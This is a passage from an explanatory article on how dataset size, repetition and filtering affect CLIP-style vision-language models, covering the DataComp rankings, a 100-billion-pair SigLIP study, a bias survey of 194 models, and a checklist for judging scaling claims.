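| Large | Similar images with a high CLIP score | 49.8% | 41.9% | 49.5% |
| Extra large | LAION's filter | 62.0% | 56.9% | 62.0% |

LAION's filter does worse than no filter at the small scale but is the best of those tested at the largest. The filter that does best at the small scale scores 35.2% at the large scale, below the unfiltered pool. Some gaps are small enough to be noise, but these two reversals are not. The trials are more reliable for ImageNet, where the same filter does best at the three larger scales.

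Dataset rankings were more robust to changes in training. DataComp-1B also beat LAION-2B and OpenAI's data when Gadre and colleagues trained B/32 and B/16 models. Changing the batch size or number of steps had little effect on the rankings.

### One hundred billion private pairs

With enough data, a team can avoid repetition. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested how much this helps. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google collected 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. They removed harmful images and personal information but didn't filter for quality or language. They then trained SigLIP models on each set for 100 billion samples. Because the subsets are random, average quality is the same in all three sets, and only variety and repetition differ. These are error rates in percent for their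 largest model, H/14. For COCO, a search counts as an error if the right photograph isn't ranked first.

| Test | 1 billion pairs (100 passes) | 10 billion (10 passes) | 100 billion (1 pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Finding COCO photographs | 64.9 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| Naming landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Naming household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
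| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

On ImageNet, going from 100 passes to 10 lowers error by 4.0 points, while going from 10 to one lowers it by only 0.7. Ten passes through a very large and varied dataset evidently do little harm, which supports the expectation that larger datasets can be repeated more times before accuracy suffers. Across all the standard tests, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 and 100 billion pairs.

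They did find a significant gain on tests of cultural diversity. The clearest, 5.4 points, is on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, where the model has to tell where a picture was taken after seeing ten labelled examples per place. Naming the objects in those photographs improved by only 1.2 points and naming landmarks by 1.3, not much more than the gain on ImageNet. The extra data seems to help the model more with telling places apart than with recognising what is in them.

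Languages that are rare on the web also gained more than common ones. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the pairs, which is 3.6 million in the 10-billion set and 36 million in the full one. Raising the share of seven rare languages from 0.8% in total to 1% each also improved retrieval in those languages, while other languages lost only a little.

The researchers used OpenAI's L/14 model to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with 5 billion random English pairs. The filtered pairs gave better results on standard tests such as ImageNet and COCO but worse results on cultural diversity, so a dataset builder who checked only the standard tests would have missed the loss. A filter trained on the researchers' own web data also lowered cultural diversity, so the loss isn't specific to OpenAI's model.

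Some problems didn't improve with scale. When labeling random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", the models picked "male" about 85% of the time, with little difference between the three sets. Google hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't rerun these experiments on it. The saturation result covers only unfiltered multilingual data and models up to H size, so it doesn't establish that 10 billion pairs are enough for every CLIP model.

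### Bias in 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) is a wider but less controlled survey. It tested 194 public models, trained on 24 datasets, to see whether larger models rely less on misleading cues. In UrbanCars, an artificial test, the model has to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears against a city or country background and beside a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups of pictures, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In a second test, CelebA, the model has to identify hair colour in portraits where hair colour is correlated with gender.

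Across all the models, the number of parameters has a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with the CelebA score and 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. For the size of the training dataset, the correlations are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. Since laboratories tend to pair large datasets with newer methods, these correlations don't establish causation.

The researchers therefore compared models that differ only in size. Larger models were better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars they lost 4.2 points on average, but with 12 gains and 13 losses. Individual results jump around too much for that average to mean a great deal:

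| Training data and method | L/14 | H/14 | bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, CLIP | 72.8% | 48.8% | 78.4% |
| DataComp-1B, CLIPA at 224 pixels | 52.8% | 79.2% | 58.4% |

H/14 is the worst of the three by a wide margin on LAION-2B but the best by a similar margin on DataComp-1B. A study of either dataset alone could have reported a large effect of model size that the other dataset contradicts. The results still support the more modest conclusion that a rising ImageNet score does not guarantee a rising worst-group score.

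Sarridis and colleagues also credit data curation with gains of up to 25 points. That figure compares the average for DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, with the average for a set they call CommonCrawl-2.5B and describe as unfiltered. The two averages cover different architectures. The "unfiltered" description is also doubtful, because an L/14 trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B reaches 77.9% on ImageNet, far above the 72.3% from unfiltered CommonPool, and the set's source and size match MetaCLIP's curated set of 2.5 billion pairs. They list DataComp-1B as filtered and CommonPool-1B as unfiltered, yet both score 62.0% on UrbanCars.

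### Questions to ask about a scaling claim

Someone who meets a scaling claim based on one dataset can check the following:

1. What exactly is supposed to carry over? An ordering of two methods has the best record. Treat an exponent, a floor or the exact position of a crossover as specific to the data, the task and the training schedule.
2. Do the curves have the same form and the same unit of compute? If one has a floor and the other doesn't, compare their predicted errors at a particular amount of compute instead of their exponents.
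3. How often did each run go through its data? Work out the number of passes for the run you are planning. If it is much higher than in the study, expect less accuracy than the curve predicts, and consider a looser filter.
4. Did the researchers predict runs that they had left out of the fit, and how much larger were those runs? A forecast for three times the compute is a weak test. Look at how many results fell outside the stated intervals.
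5. Did they measure both methods beyond the point where the curves cross? If not, the winner at large scale is an extrapolation.
6. Did they tune the settings separately for each method and scale? Otherwise a difference in slope may reflect poor settings at one end.
7. Did the selection of the data involve the test? For DFN, ImageNet and COCO aren't neutral judges.
8. Do the tests cover the intended use? Look for results in the relevant languages and for the worst-served groups, because ImageNet can improve while these stand still.
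9. Has anyone repeated the comparison on a second dataset with the same code? If not, a few short runs on another open dataset, long enough to pass the expected crossover, would be more informative than one more large model on the original data.
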